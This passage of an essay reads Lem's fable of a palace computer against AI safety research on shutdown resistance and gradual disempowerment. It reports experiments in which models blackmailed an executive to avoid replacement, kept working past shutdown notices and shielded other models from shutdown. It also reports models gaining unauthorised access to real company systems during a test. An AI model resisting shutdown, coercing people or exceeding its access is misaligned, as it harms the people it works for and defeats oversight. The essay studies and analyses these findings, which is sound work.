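Most models still blackmailed the executive even when they had been given no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same aims. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake. Others distrusted the executive because of his affair, or asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The palace computer's speech has a similar mixture of grievance and a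 high opinion of its own record.

### Changing the instructions

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test with no affair or opportunity for blackmail. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. The models used a command to request each new problem. Partway through, they learned that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

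Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause by building a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varying what they told the model. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look round the computer's files.

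| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown might come, with an order to allow it | 84% |
| Order to put shutdown above everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths was finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran each version a thousand times. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the maths, or at least save its answers, and had not worked out which instruction took priority. They conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, although they do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

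The last row is closest to the cellar scene, because the king waits until the dragon is gone before he reaches for the switch, so the palace computer has no unfinished task to protect. Gemini complied every time in that position, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Lem's computer therefore has the motive that Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for and did not find. The blackmail experiment without an assigned goal matches the tale better, but its results are harder to interpret.

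The discussion under their post was about whether the distinction matters. One commenter argued that a model needs no standing goal of survival, because the result is much the same if it works out in each new task that shutdown would get in the way. The reply was that a motive that comes from the task is far easier to manage, because whoever sets the task can add a rule that overrides it. Both sides have a point, but the second depends on somebody thinking of the rule beforehand, and Poleander usually discovers which conditions he needed only when a claw appears.

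Thorstad doubts that any of this tells us much about catastrophe. Survival may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so knowing that survival is useful to the agent is not enough to predict what it will do. He adds that Palisade studied a single harmless task and that, once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These points fairly limit what the test can prove, but they are less reassuring about ordinary use, where people who have not foreseen a conflict will not have written clear instructions for it.

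### Staged tests and later models

Critics also object, with good evidence, that the scenarios are contrived. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares its position to an escape room, where a voice warns that taking the key will end the game and a player naturally suspects a puzzle. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports another Google DeepMind finding, that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, which businesses hardly ever do in their prompts. But the same article describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown without any such emphasis.

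A model's actions can do harm even when it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but someone had left the internet connected, and the models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

Newer models do much better on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues traced the original behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted largely of ordinary chat and did not cover models using software tools on their own. They think Claude took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

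Training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked even better, although in these the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Claude Opus 4.5, released after these changes to training, scored zero on the tests.

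The same work shows that a blackmail rate near zero can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on imitations of the test, also had one, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out more generally that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell when training has merely taught a model to pass the tests.

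Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judges it very unlikely that the company has missed severe, pervasive faults of this kind in its models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's treatment of misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's own document, without the level of access that the company has since described in an announcement on independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions. A review on those terms can test the company's reasoning but cannot independently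 check the evidence behind it.

The result about dramatic stories is the most interesting one for the tale. If a model resists its owners partly because it has read how machines in stories behave, some of its motive comes from the people who wrote those stories. That fits the satirical reading, in which a machine picks up the manners of the court it serves, better than it fits Omohundro's general argument about goals. The task-driven resistance in Palisade's test still supports Omohundro's argument.

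### Ruling without seizing anything

The palace computer says it already governs because the king always consults it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how something similar could happen to a whole society without any machine wanting power.

The argument starts with why economies and states serve people. Part of the reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another part is that economies and states need people's work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that need. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and workers spend their wages on the things they want. If AI does most of the work, that money stops flowing to workers, and businesses have less reason to supply what they need. Similarly, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that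 keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't, so even managers who dislike the change have to go along. People might remain rich and still end up with little say in what the economy is for.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that AI could become as hard to remove from markets or armies as a power grid is to shut down, because switching it off would cause enormous harm. By that standard the palace computer has little hold on Poleander, who expects to manage well without it once the dragon is gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions to AI or depending on it is not enough. The king is clearly not disempowered by this test, since he can always refuse advice.

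His subjects are in a worse position. A ruler who fights with machines does not need his people to be willing to fight for him. He needs their taxes, but he can ignore their complaints about the napalm. They have lost most of their influence to him long before any machine disobeys an order. The two readings overlap here, because the machines make the tyranny possible by doing exactly what he tells them.

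Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He argues that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the political movements and changes of attitude that would counter it. People also respond to what they expect of a technology, so serious conflict over AI could begin well before machines can replace anyone. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

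Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence government and public opinion, which would weaken people's means of resisting. Jedlička is right that this is no reason to leave the resistance out. His argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed.

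Kybera offers little help in deciding between these readings. Its people complain about the tax but pay it. It also has no rivals, so it lacks the competition that drives the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Poleander can give up his military machines without fearing a neighbour who has kept his, which very few real governments could do.

### Slippers as a remedy

On the satirical reading, the ending is a cure, because the trouble began with King Poleander's appetite for war and he loses it. Gall's argument that the danger lies in what people want from technology fits this reading, since Poleander still has his engineers and machines and has changed only his wishes. But the cure depends on one man staying frightened, and nothing in Kybera would stop his heir from ordering a new enemy.

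On the control reading, the king is simply lucky. The slippers work because the computer is within reach, has exposed glass valves and is halfway through changing shape. They would have been useless against the dragon on the Moon. The king is even luckier that the second garbling produces wire, since the last time an order was wrong by a letter, the result was a dragon.

He has not solved the problem of the switch, either. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that explains why the problem is difficult. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its off button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

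Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has made a request. A palace computer of that kind would enjoy being on until the king asked it to stop, and would then stop. Some versions of this answer require giving up Thornley's assumption about the button, and Thorstad warns that existing technical solutions make models perform noticeably worse. Poleander's computer isn't built this way, so he has only his slipper to rely on when he tells it to rest.

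The readings disagree most sharply over the civil cybernetics the king keeps. The satirical reading treats it as the harmless kind. But gradual disempowerment would happen in civilian life, through work and administration, and a king who now concerns himself only with civil machines may well build more of them. The ones Lem describes pose little threat, because if the stones and clouds fell silent, people would just trip more often and get wet.

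### What a fable can support

Lem's story shows how an obedient machine could conceivably cause a disaster, or how a helpful one could become dangerous once its work was done. It is not evidence of how likely either outcome is, because Lem decided what happens, including the palace computer's rebellion. More stories about rebellious machines would be evidence only of writers' interest in the subject.

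Fiction can, however, affect the machines. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction, much of which shows them behaving badly. To test the idea, they generated stories about AIs behaving well and trained models on them. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In one comparison, training on a large set of such stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

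This is good evidence that well-chosen stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that old science fiction caused the bad behaviour, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones. They are also unsure which features of the stories matter. Nobody has measured the effect of a single tale, and one short fable in a model's vast training data probably has almost no effect.

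The finding complicates any comparison between the tale and the tests. If a model turns on its owner when threatened with replacement because it learned this behavior from stories like Lem's, its resemblance to the tale is partly a copy. The resemblance is then not independent confirmation that machines would behave this way without such stories.
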